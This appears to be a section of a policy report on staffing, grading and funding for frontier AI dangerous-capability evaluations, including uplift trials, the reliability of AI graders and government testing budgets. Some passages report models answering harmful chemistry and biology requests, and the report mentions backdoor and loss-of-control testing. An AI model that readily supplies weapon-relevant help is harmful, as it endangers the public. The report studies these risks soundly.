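Designing an uplift trial takes a different kind of specialist, one who understands both experiments on people and how AI models behave. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) approached 53 people and interviewed 16 such specialists in July and August 2025. They started with researchers who had published studies and asked each interviewee to suggest others. Shen Zhou Hong, a co-author, was also first author of the paper on the Active Site trial.

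In later rounds, interviewees often named people who were already on the list, which Paskov and colleagues took as a sign that they had nearly run out of experts they could reach. One interviewee said that "the AI uplift world, it's still kind of small." Ten of the 16 interviewees had worked on only one uplift study. All but two were at institutions known to be in the United States, and only one worked for an AI company, although the researchers had repeatedly invited others.

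This probably understates the supply. People tend to recommend others in their own circle, so some repeated recommendations were to be expected, and staff at AI companies may have stayed away because of confidentiality rules. The interviews are also more than a year old. But even if the true number was several times larger, it would still have been small for a method that companies and governments now want to use in decisions about releasing models.

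The interviewees described compromises caused by the shortage of suitable participants. One interviewee studying legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Others pointed out that researchers can't recruit real attackers and have to use students or professionals with quite different motives. An interviewee working on a cyber study worried about whether its laboratory resembled real networks, because "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Judging that realism also takes someone who knows how attacks happen.

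Some of this shortage looks fixable. Paskov and colleagues think that uplift research makes far too little use of medicine, psychology and economics, which have run randomised trials for decades. A good trial manager from medicine would still have to learn how to stop participants in the comparison group from using AI, and what to do when a model changes halfway through the study, but learning this takes much less time than training as a virologist. Righetti's argument that talent limits trials more than money does is stronger if we count only people who already have these skills than if we include those who could learn them.

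There is also evidence that money can attract specialists. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025, adding people in virology, machine learning, software and policy. But a small team can triple much more easily than a large one, and SecureBio may have hired these people away from other evaluators.

### Rising demand

Testing that companies once did by choice is becoming a legal duty. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. A developer can meet a reporting duty with its own staff, but an audit needs someone from outside the company. Lawmakers in Illinois (SB 315) and California (AB 1405) have also taken up audits.

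In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. This needs more specialists than ordinary testing, because any number of developers can run the same set of questions, but an evaluator who works inside one company and sees its unreleased models can't easily do the same at a rival. If each company took one specialist for each of biology, chemistry, cyber and loss of control, the two would need eight people, and every other developer that followed would need four more.

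Uplift trials would also need some of the same people. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year. At that pace, running two trials a year would keep at least eight people busy full time, though Righetti argues in a METR post that later trials could go faster.

If the supply of specialists doesn't keep up, the work may go to less qualified people rather than slow down, because it is easier for a law to require a signed audit than to require that the auditor know virology. The EU Code excuses a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator, which avoids a bad audit but leaves the developer with none.

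### A few suppliers, and who pays them

The main American developers already use the same few outside specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic both use SecureBio's virology questions, and SecureBio tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra before release. It also worked with the consultancy Deloitte and the laboratory company Signature Science to develop long virology tasks that Anthropic uses. The on-screen novice study by Zhang and colleagues has 19 authors, seven of whom work at SecureBio. Irregular has a similar position in cyber, and a fault in a test environment it ran led to the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July.

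Sharing suppliers makes results easier to compare, and SecureBio's specialists have probably seen more models from more developers than any company's own biologists have. But a shared supplier's mistakes also affect every developer that relies on it. If SecureBio underestimated some route to a weapon, two companies' safety cases would have the same gap, and a reader who compared them would be reassured to find that they agreed.

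Outside specialists also depend on the developers whose models they judge. Some work for a fee, and even unpaid evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. SecureBio ended its summary by thanking OpenAI for the opportunity and looking forward to working with developers again. It says it kept control of its methods, though OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. It also published an unflattering result, which suggests it was not merely trying to please OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

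The pressure is more likely to affect which specialists a company invites back. If a company thought the chemist who scored Mythos 5.1 at 0 had misunderstood the exercise, it might in good faith choose someone else next time. After a few rounds, its panel would consist of people who largely share its views. Such a panel could understate the danger, or overstate it if its members find the models impressive.

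The problem is worse when the experts work for the company that built the model. For the first time, Anthropic had its STEM Fellows, scientists who work at the company, try to design a harmful agent with Mythos 5.1. They judged that the plans were only marginally feasible and that they had needed their own expertise to get useful answers. The Fellows know the subject and can work with the model for longer than outsiders can, but a reader cannot check whether someone without ties to Anthropic would have reached the same view.

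Paskov and colleagues report that one interviewee had found a contract can guarantee outside researchers the right to publish, but they add that this depends on who has the stronger negotiating position. Of the 16 studies they discussed, three will probably never appear because of commercial or security concerns. Another interviewee complained that developers' published summaries of uplift studies often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a long planning exercise.

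### Can an AI do the grading?

Having another AI model mark the answers can save specialists' time. Researchers test such graders by having human experts mark some of the same answers and measuring how closely the model's marks match theirs.

AI graders have done best in cybersecurity. *SecRespond* (2026) tested AI agents on responding to break-ins and used three AI models as graders. A security expert marked 10 attempts at each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the AI marks. The expert's marks and the AI marks had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum, and the AI graders were slightly stricter. This agreement is impressive, although the study used only one expert for the comparison. Such tasks also suit AI grading, because each checkpoint describes something definite that an agent either did or didn't do.

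For professional reasoning, where answers are less clear-cut, AI graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *PRBench* (2025) reports a Cohen's kappa of about 0.60 between the better AI graders and human experts, and 0.59 between two experts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found similar agreement on planning chemistry experiments, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 between AI and expert marks, compared with 0.65 between the two chemists.

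If two experts agree only moderately, an AI grader that agrees with them equally often has met a low bar. Such figures don't prove that an AI can replace an expert, though people often take them as proof. Two specialists who disagree can also explain their reasons, and one may persuade the other that she missed something. When an AI grader gives a different mark, it might have detected a real flaw or accepted a confidently stated mistake, and only a specialist can tell which.

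AI graders can also do worse on work written by AI. *BenGER* (2026) covers legal reasoning in German law, where human reviewers disagree widely. On average, the AI grader's marks were almost identical to the reviewers'. The researchers then tested whether a grader could replace a human expert, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Against a single expert, one grader scored 0.60 on answers written by people and 0.00 on answers written by AI models. This result comes from only one grader and one expert's marks, in a subject unrelated to weapons, but it is worrying for dangerous-capability tests, where AI writes every answer.

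In the most relevant study, on chemical and biological risk, *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI grader with three experts, who agreed closely with one another. The grader gave two scores out of 100, one for how well a model resists a persistent attacker and one for how usable its harmful answers are when an attack succeeds. Its rankings roughly matched the experts', with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, but its scores were higher than theirs by 23.8 points for resistance and 18.4 for usable harm. A company relying on the grader would therefore think its model was both harder to break and more dangerous once broken than the experts did.

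Such a bias matters little for ranking models, which is all Jin and colleagues use their grader for, but it matters a great deal for a threshold. If a company had to act when an answer scored 50 out of 100 for harm, an answer that experts scored at 35 would get about 53 from the AI and set off a false alarm. Subtracting 18 points from every score would correct the average but not the individual errors. With a rank correlation of 0.63, the grader and the experts would disagree about which of two answers is worse in more than a quarter of pairs, assuming the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

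The table puts these results side by side. The rows use different measures, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

| Study | Subject | AI grader and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecRespond* | Responding to cyber attacks | Correlation 0.96 | Only one expert |
| *PRBench* | Professional reasoning | Kappa about 0.60 | Kappa 0.59 |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Planning chemistry experiments | Correlations 0.59 and 0.72 | Correlation 0.65 |
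| *BenGER* | German law | Passed on human answers, failed on AI answers | Marks differed by 23.9 points on average |
| Jin and colleagues | Chemical and biological risk | Rank correlations 0.78 and 0.63, marks 18–24 points too high | Agreement 0.91 and 0.85 |

AI graders therefore work best in cyber, where programs can already do much of the marking, and are least reliable where testers most need specialists. They can still save a lot of time, because experts can mark a few dozen answers, compare their marks with the AI's to see how far to trust it, and leave it to mark thousands more. The experts have to mark a new sample whenever the subject or style of the answers changes, which happens with most new models. In nuclear testing, someone with a clearance would have to mark even the sample, because the grader would need the secret answers too.

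## How far do government budgets decide what gets tested?

A government institute can pay specialists to test a risk that no developer wants to pay for, but how many risks it can cover depends partly on its budget. UK AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISI.

### British and American money

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. The last four years add up to the £240 million in the government's June 2025 spending plans, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported as part of a £2 billion package for AI. According to a footnote in the department's plan, the money is meant to "maintain current operations", which leaves no room for growth. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will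 buy about a sixth less than £66 million did in 2025–26.

The department calls its figures a guide and says it will move money towards programmes that do well. But DSIT (2026) reported in May that the Treasury had given it no extra money since the 2025 settlement, so the department would have to fund any increase for the institute from its own budget.

A flat budget is harder to manage when tests quickly stop being useful. If UK AISI needs more engineers each year to replace tests like Zero Energy, which took five months to build, it will have to move them from other work.

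Congress funds CAISI through NIST, the standards institute. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reported in January that the 2026 deal gave NIST $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for the centre. The centre had also received $10 million in each of the two previous years. In November AP put this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies that the British budget of £60 million is about $80 million.

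These two institutes' budgets don't show what each country spends on testing. CAISI's $10 million doesn't cover NNSA's nuclear red-teaming or the NSA's cyber benchmark. UK AISI gets help from other parts of government and spends some of its money on safeguards research.

Even so, an institute's budget affects what kind of test it can afford. The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is 2–3% of UK AISI's annual budget and nearly a fifth of CAISSI's. A trial large enough to detect a rise in novices' success from 5% to 10% would cost between $5.4 million and $10.7 million, which could use up CAISSI's whole budget for the year. The same money would pay for much more cyber testing, so a director with a small budget has a reason to favour cyber tests even if she thinks biology is the greater danger.

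### The other institutes

Other governments publish less budget information, and most of their figures date from when they announced or set up their institutes. The dollar amounts below are rough conversions.

| Body | Published money | In US dollars | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £60 million a year | $80 million a year | About 200 |
| CAISSI | Up to $10 million a year | $10 million a year | Unknown |
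| EU AI Office | €9.08 million for outside testing | $10.5 million in total | More than 125, on all its duties |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | $7 million a year | Unknown |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | $20 million in total | Unknown |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the centre that became its institute | $39 million in total | Unknown |
| Japan | Unknown | Unknown | About 30 in 2025, with a target of 200 |
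| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | About 30 planned at launch |

The American centre's budget is therefore closer to those of the Canadian and Singaporean institutes than to that of the British one. Some of these institutes may also spend much of their money on standards and guidance. Most of the EU AI Office's staff enforce or explain the AI Act, and few would ever test a model.

Japan's target of an institute about the size of Britain's shows that a government can decide to catch up. But hiring 170 more people will be slow if they all have to understand both AI models and a dangerous subject.

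### What the full American centre would cost

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has published the most detailed costing of a government testing centre. In spring 2026 it estimated the staff and computing needed for each task that Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department had asked the centre to do.

IFP starts from the roughly $15 million the centre has for 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. When the loan runs out, the centre's funding will fall back to $10 million.

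IFP estimates that a limited centre would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. It allows about $350,000 for each technical employee, which covers a salary of $195,200 plus benefits, buildings and administration. At that rate, the centre's $10 million would pay for about 28 technical employees, with nothing left for computing. One laboratory trial at Active Site's price would cost as much as five technical employees.

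The larger budget has four workstreams. The table converts the cost of each into a number of staff at $350,000 per person, assuming all the money is spent on staff, and lists what the limited centre would give up.

| Workstream | Full cost | People | What the limited centre would drop or cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 | Hackathons, joint work with the Pentagon's research agency |
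| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 | Standards beyond a baseline |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 | Frequent testing, most work with intelligence agencies |
| Sharing findings and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 | Guidance on AI incidents, protecting companies' AI secrets from theft |

The four add up to $52 million. IFP then adds leaders and support staff, 10% for other overhead, another 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. At its ratio of one support employee for every six to ten technical employees, the total comes to between $74 million and $79 million, a little below IFP's upper figure of $84 million.

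The limited centre would keep its core tests, which check new American and foreign models for cyber risks, for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and for Chinese propaganda and hidden backdoors. It would also do basic research on foreign AI, hold two meetings a year with outsiders and keep a small team working on international standards.

An $84 million centre would differ from a $26 million one mostly in how often and how thoroughly it could test, and in its work other than testing. Its more comprehensive set of tests might cover more risks, but IFP does not include loss of control among the core tests that even the smaller centre would run. A centre could get three times the money and still leave out a domain because nobody had asked it to cover it.

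IFP advocates a bigger centre. In April, it and 25 other organisations signed a letter to Congress, published by the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asking for more money for NIST and the centre. IFP's estimate relies partly on interviews with evaluation organisations, which tend to favour more evaluation, and on a comparison with UK AISI's staffing. This helps explain why the full American budget comes out almost the same as the British one.

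One of IFP's comparisons looks wrong. It says the United States would spend $850 million a year on its centre if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. US federal spending is about $7 trillion a year, roughly four times British public spending of about £1.3 trillion. Four times the British institute's $80 million to $90 million is about $350 million. That is still 35 times what the US centre gets, so the mistake doesn't change the argument much.

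The estimate is also too low because IFP assumes the centre will do most of its engineering at the start, since a finished test "can run for many years before needing major updates". But in cyber and biology, models have beaten many tests within months. If the centre had to replace its tests every year or two, it could not move the engineers on to other work, and the $24.6 million for developing tests would be a permanent expense.

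The 8% allowance for computing, about $5.7 million a year, could also be too small. It is enough to rerun UK AISI's 71 short cyber tasks about 1,600 times at today's usual budgets. But testing one model on those tasks with very long attempts could cost about $530,000, so the allowance would cover about ten models. IFP may have allowed too little for finding out what a well-funded attacker could do, which is where extra computing matters most.

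IFP also expects the Energy and Homeland Security departments to help build the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This is sensible because those departments already have the specialists, but the $84 million therefore doesn't cover the full cost of testing those risks.

### What Congress has done so far

The Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in 2027, almost exactly the amount in IFP's limited version. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) breaks down the $16 million increase. About $11 million is for evaluating American and foreign AI systems for abilities, weaknesses and national security threats. The other $5 million is for researching and publishing evaluations, and for promoting AI that protects free speech and American values. The administration made the request in April, two months before officials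 told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.

The request would also pay for 34 new positions in NIST's AI work. At IFP's rate, they would cost about $12 million of the $16 million, leaving about $4 million for computing, contracts and everything else. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's new total at $28 million, probably because it includes a further $0.9 million of general adjustments to NIST's AI budget.

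The administration proposed cuts to most of NIST's other work. It asked to reduce NIST's budget for biotechnology measurement and standards by a third, from $57 million to $38 million. That $19 million cut is larger than the centre's entire proposed increase. The biologists who do the measurement work are the obvious people for the centre to ask for help, although the work itself isn't testing for weapons.

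The House Appropriations Committee sent its 2027 spending bill to the full House in May. It provides $725 million for NIST's research programmes, which fund the centre. A summary by the committee's Democrats puts this at $119 million below 2026. The administration's plan had almost the same total, $729 million, so the House figure leaves room for the $27 million if NIST accepts similar cuts elsewhere. It also makes it harder for NIST to shift existing money to the centre, which was another of IFP's suggestions.

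A separate bill would make the centre permanent in law. In late June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a version by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill. The $20 million is less than the administration had asked for, and Obernolte called it insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because he accepted that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

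The House Science Committee's record of the session shows that it passed, on a voice vote, an amendment by George Whitesides, a California Democrat, that requires the centre to assess trends in AI systems doing AI research on their own. This would bring part of the loss-of-control risk into the centre's remit for the first time, but with no extra money. The centre would have to move staff from other work or ask developers for their own figures.

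The bill also limits hiring directly, by capping how many "critical technical experts" the centre can employ. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too. At a hearing in July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said it was hard to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that he wanted to bring people in for short "tours of duty". That would suit software engineers who want a year or two in government, but it would work less well for classified testing, because someone who needs months to get a clearance would spend much of the tour waiting.

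On 12 November, six weeks into the 2027 fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its spending bills for that year. The House and Senate had yet to agree on a final version. A few days earlier, AP was still reporting the centre's allocation as $10 million.

### Who decides what the money is for

Congress and the White House also influence testing through the instructions they attach to funding. The 2026 spending deal directs NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and other foreign models. NIST (2026) described the centre's testing in March as covering general ability, cyber, chemical and biological risks, Chinese models, and how well AI agents resist attack. The centre could have spent the time it gave to Chinese models on another risk domain, such as manipulation. It had a good reason to test them, since anyone can download many of them, but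 politicians also wanted them tested.

IFP mentions a stopgap in which other agencies could buy evaluations from the centre, under a law that lets one part of the government pay another for work. This would bring in money quickly and give those agencies a say in what gets tested. Each agency would naturally pay for tests of the risks it was responsible for, so a bank regulator might pay for cyber tests, but no agency has an obvious reason to pay for tests of manipulation.

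The centre also depends on what partners are willing to build. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for AI, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem that it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts chose the questions and people with doctorates reviewed them. Many of the questions are ambiguous, because the same procedure could produce something useful or something dangerous.

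Scale tested about 30 leading models. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models often rated a question's danger differently from the experts. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered the question. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't.

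DualChem shows how much chemistry a model knows and how willing it is to share that knowledge. OpenAI did not report either one separately for GPT-6 Astra. Scale also presents the benchmark as a measure of how much a model could help a novice, but only an uplift trial could show that.

Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says that Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. This is only Scale's account, but it is plausible, because chemical weapons were already among the centre's priorities and developers were doing much less on them than on biology or cyber. If it is right, a small institute directed a partner to a neglected risk, whereas a company choosing for itself might have preferred an area with more customers.

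The arrangement was also cheap for the government. The two organisations worked under a cooperative research agreement, which lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and facilities but not pay its partner. Two well-known biology benchmarks cost roughly $1,200 a question. At that rate, 600 questions would cost about $720,000, or 7% of the centre's annual funding. Because Scale covered its own costs, the centre didn't have to give up two employees to pay for the benchmark.

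Fenkell says Scale could "easily" do the same for any other domain. That may be true of domains where uncleared experts can write the questions, but not of nuclear weapons. An unpaid partner also has to gain something other than money, and Scale gets publicity and a closer relationship with a possible customer. Meta bought a large stake in Scale in 2025, so a developer whose models the government might test partly owns the company that wrote the questions. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, which makes it important to keep Scale's staff and Meta's apart.

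### The EU's separate pots of money

The European Commission divided its money by risk in advance. In 2025 its AI Office invited bids for outside help with assessing general-purpose models, in a tender worth up to €9.08 million and split into six lots. Four lots match the main risks in the EU's Code of Practice, so the first covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The fifth covers wider risks to society, and the sixth is for software to run tests on AI agents.

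Under this system, a bidder who is good at cyber can't take the money meant for manipulation, and the office can't quietly drop a risk for being awkward to test. Manipulation benefits most clearly, because it has its own contract in Europe, while OpenAI's card for Astra includes no tests for it and NIST didn't list it among the American centre's subjects.

The amounts are small, though. An even split would give each lot about €1.5 million (roughly $1.75 million), which is less than the Active Site trial cost. The contractor for the first lot would have to cover four kinds of weapon with that money. It could pay for question sets and expert interviews, but not for a wet-lab trial for any of them. The same sum might pay for better testing of manipulation, because those tests don't need a laboratory.

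Splitting money equally between risks also reflects their size no better than letting costs decide the split. Many experts think biological weapons pose a much larger risk than the other three kinds. If they're right, a contractor who gave each kind a quarter of the first lot would spend too little on biology. The Commission chose its lots to match an unranked list of risks in the Code.

### Three names and a run of directors

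The American centre has also had trouble keeping its leaders. AP reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, former Energy Department official Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported in August that Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had become acting director. Raman also runs NIST, whose total budget the administration wants to cut by more than half. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and AP reported that other staff had left.

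It is unclear who ran the centre even when it had a director. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* dates the invitation to about six months before October, or around the time of the April firing.

The centre's name has changed almost as often. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, after Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Obernolte's bill, which the committee approved before the latest change, would have named it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

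The centre's first change of name also brought new priorities, including more attention to foreign models and national security. Frequent changes of leadership probably do more harm to tests that take a long time to build. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, and DualChem came out 20 months later, under the centre's third name. A wet-lab trial on Active Site's schedule would take more than a year and need a director willing to commit a large part of the budget at the start. Three people ran the centre between April and November 2026, and none of them could count on still running it when the results of such a trial came in.

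More money would solve only part of this. With $27 million the centre could run more tests of the risks it already covers, and it might persuade a permanent director to take the job. But it would also have to hire 34 people who could earn more elsewhere, while the White House was planning to move three senior officials out of the centre. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is some evidence that the company finds the centre's testing useful, though a developer may also prefer a tester it already knows to a new regulator.

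## How can more risks be tested with the same money and people?

Britain's institute has a flat budget until 2030, and the American centre's next budget is still before Congress. Evaluators who want better tests for chemistry, manipulation or nuclear weapons will have to get more out of the money, clearances and specialists they already have.

### Trials that several companies share

Righetti's twice-yearly wet-lab trials would cost each AI company less if several of them shared the bill, as he suggests in his METR post.

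Much of the saving from a joint trial comes from sharing a comparison group. Three companies that each copied the Active Site trial would need three groups with AI and three with only the internet, or 456 people at 76 per group. A joint trial could compare all three models with one internet-only group, so it would need only 304 people. If 60% of the original trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed, the joint trial would cost about $2.65 million, or roughly $880,000 per model. Two joint trials a year would cost each company about $1.8 million, slightly less than one trial of its own.

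Companies have already jointly paid for a trial. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the largest developers, announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding a wet-lab study of novices with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The forum didn't name the research team, but its description closely fits the Active Site trial. Nobody appears to have run such trials twice a year.

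Sharing has drawbacks. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts had to review the forum's study and decide whether and when to publish the results. Companies may also dislike a published ranking of whose model helps novices most. And a trial can understate what a model could do for a more practised user. Righetti reports that 40% of Active Site's participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped it find the fault.

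He also raises the possibility of a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting people as new models came out. It would shorten the wait for results but occupy the experienced staff all year, and he considers them scarcer than money.

### What the existing funds have paid for

The Frontier Model Forum also manages the *AI Safety Fund*, a pool of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The fund paid for the virology test VCT and for a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. In December 2025 the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 more projects, chosen from over 100 proposals and given just over $5 million in total. The average grant of about $460,000 would pay for a question set like VCT but only a quarter of a trial like Active Site's.

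The UK AI Security Institute has three grant programmes. The first phase of its Systemic Safety Grants was worth £4 million, according to Quinn in *UK Gov Scheme Launched to Boost AI Safety Research*, and the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 winners. The Challenge Fund is worth £5 million, according to Grants Online's *New £5 Million Fund for Research on AI Security (UK / Worldwide)*. The largest programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put its total at £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

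| Programme | Money | Projects | Subjects, judging mainly by project titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, second round | Just over $5 million | 11 | Biology 4, cyber 3, AI agents and their oversight 3, general safeguards 1 |
| Systemic Safety Grants | £4 million | 20 | Effects on infrastructure, work, public services and privacy; 2 on false information |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Unknown | Misuse, human oversight of AI, resilience of society |
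| Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 | Loss of control |

None of the 31 titles in the first two rows mentions chemical or nuclear weapons. Two of the AI Safety Fund's projects compare people working with and without AI, and both seem to be about cyber. The Alignment Project has by far the most money, but it mostly pays for research into safer systems, so it does little to increase the number of tests.

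Grants have limits that a bigger institute budget wouldn't have. When the AI Safety Fund started, it supported only research on models already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, so its grants could not fund early testing of new models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* says the Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, which is hard on a small evaluator that has to rent a laboratory before it is paid. The institute's *The Alignment Project* says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

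### Private money for the American centre

CAISI can't easily take gifts, so IFP recommends the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a non-profit foundation for NIST. The senators behind an earlier version said it would "mobilize private and philanthropic funding", according to MeriTalk's *NIST Foundation Bill Gets Senate Companion*. The National Institutes of Health has had a similar foundation since the 1990s, through which drug companies help pay for research.

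A foundation could pay for fellowships or for a joint project like DualChem, the chemistry benchmark, without relying on an unpaid partner. IFP accepts that a foundation couldn't replace public funding for the centre's core work. FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate* reported that the bill was back in both chambers, but in February 2026 AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (2025) still listed no Senate action since the bill's introduction on 1 April 2025.

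The obvious donors are the companies whose models the centre tests. A foundation could refuse gifts tied to a particular test, but a centre that relied on private fellowships might still hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed the donors.

### Assessors who already have clearances

Mingyan Liu's Federation of American Scientists paper on the NSA's cyber benchmark proposes easing the shortage of cleared testers by giving the work to federally funded research and development centres, private bodies that work almost entirely for the government. She names four with experience of cyber security and AI, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so AI developers can't become their paying clients.

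The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) sets out the full plan. The agencies write the classified benchmark. When a developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns a centre to test it on secure computers. For each standard, the centre reports that the model exceeds it, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined", and the NSA's director makes the final decision. The "undetermined" grade would help readers, at least those with clearances, tell a weak test from a reassuring one.

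Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, or starting with a smaller pilot. The plan would save scarce clearances, but even $20 million a year is more than the roughly $15 million CAISSI has for 2026. An extra assessor would also use up part of the 30 days the government gets with a model.

Liu compares the scheme with FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors write the reports and agencies decide. But cloud companies pay their own FedRAMP assessors, whereas the Defense Department would pay the centres. The centres would therefore be independent of developers but not of the NSA, which is part of the department. They could catch a technical mistake in the benchmark but might be slow to tell their main customer that its standard was wrong.

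Nobody has used this arrangement for the cyber benchmark. The closest precedent is nuclear, because the Energy Department sponsors the three weapons laboratories as centres of this kind. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* describes a February 2026 proposal to use the department's laboratories to evaluate AI systems more generally. The proposal could bring cleared weapons scientists into regular testing if the department released them from other work.

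### Tasks that need no secret answer key

Evaluators can also reduce the need for clearances by testing a harmless task that takes similar skills to the dangerous one. Biologists already do this. At Los Alamos, for example, novices made proinsulin. A nuclear equivalent might use unclassified engineering problems that resemble parts of weapon work. Uncleared staff could run the test on every model and keep the answers on ordinary computers.

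But a stand-in task is useful only if success at it says something about the real one. Specialists can check this in stages:

1. They break the dangerous task into steps and mark the ones that usually stop people.
2. They design a harmless task that includes as many of those steps as possible, and other specialists judge the match without having seen the first group's reasoning.
3. They give it to people who can do the real task and to people with similar training who can't. If weapons designers do no better than other physicists, the stand-in measures general physics.
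4. In a secure setting, they run several models on both the stand-in and the real questions, and look for models that fail the first but pass the second.

For nuclear weapons, all four stages need people with security clearance, because the steps of the real work are classified. But they are needed only when someone designs or rechecks a stand-in, not for every new model. The results may need a security review, because a list of harmless problems that weapons designers find easy could reveal which skills matter. NNSA had a similar difficulty when it wrote the warning signs for Anthropic's filter.

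A stand-in can easily pass the last stage by accident. Righetti notes that models' scores on many benchmarks rise together across subjects, so almost any stand-in would rank an old model below a new one, just as the real questions would. Comparing models of similar general ability is a harder test. Ruling out dangerous misses, where a model fails the stand-in but can do the real task, also takes many models. If a quarter of the models that fail the stand-in can do the real task, checking ten of those that fail would still turn up no misses about 6% of the time.

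Harmless wet-lab tasks that stand in for dangerous ones can't be fully checked, because no ethics board should let volunteers attempt the dangerous version. Experts can compare the steps of the two tasks, and trained virologists should find the harmless one much easier than novices do, but how well it matches a real attack remains a matter of judgement.

### Borrowed people and shared tools

IFP lists two ways for CAISSI to borrow staff. A university or non-profit can lend someone under a federal law on staff exchanges, or another agency can send an employee and keep paying the salary. Based on IFP's figure of $350,000 a year per technical employee, borrowing ten people whose agencies keep paying them would save the centre $3.5 million a year. Someone from the Energy Department might also already have a clearance, which would avoid months of vetting.

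IFP regards such loans as a stopgap that couldn't staff even its limited version of the centre. Loans also don't add to the number of specialists, so a weapons physicist who spends a year at CAISI isn't red-teaming models for NNSA that year. Short loans for writing a question set or checking a stand-in task make more sense, because the centre can keep using the result after the specialist leaves. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a Senate bill that would widen federal powers to hire AI experts and require audits of temporary fellows.

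Shared software saves engineers' time in a similar way, though someone still has to write the tasks. UK AISI's free tool Inspect now has companion tools for sandboxing (isolating a model during a test), cyber evaluations, and experiments on controlling AI agents. Beaumont (2025) says in *Our 2025 year in review* that governments, companies and academics around the world use them.

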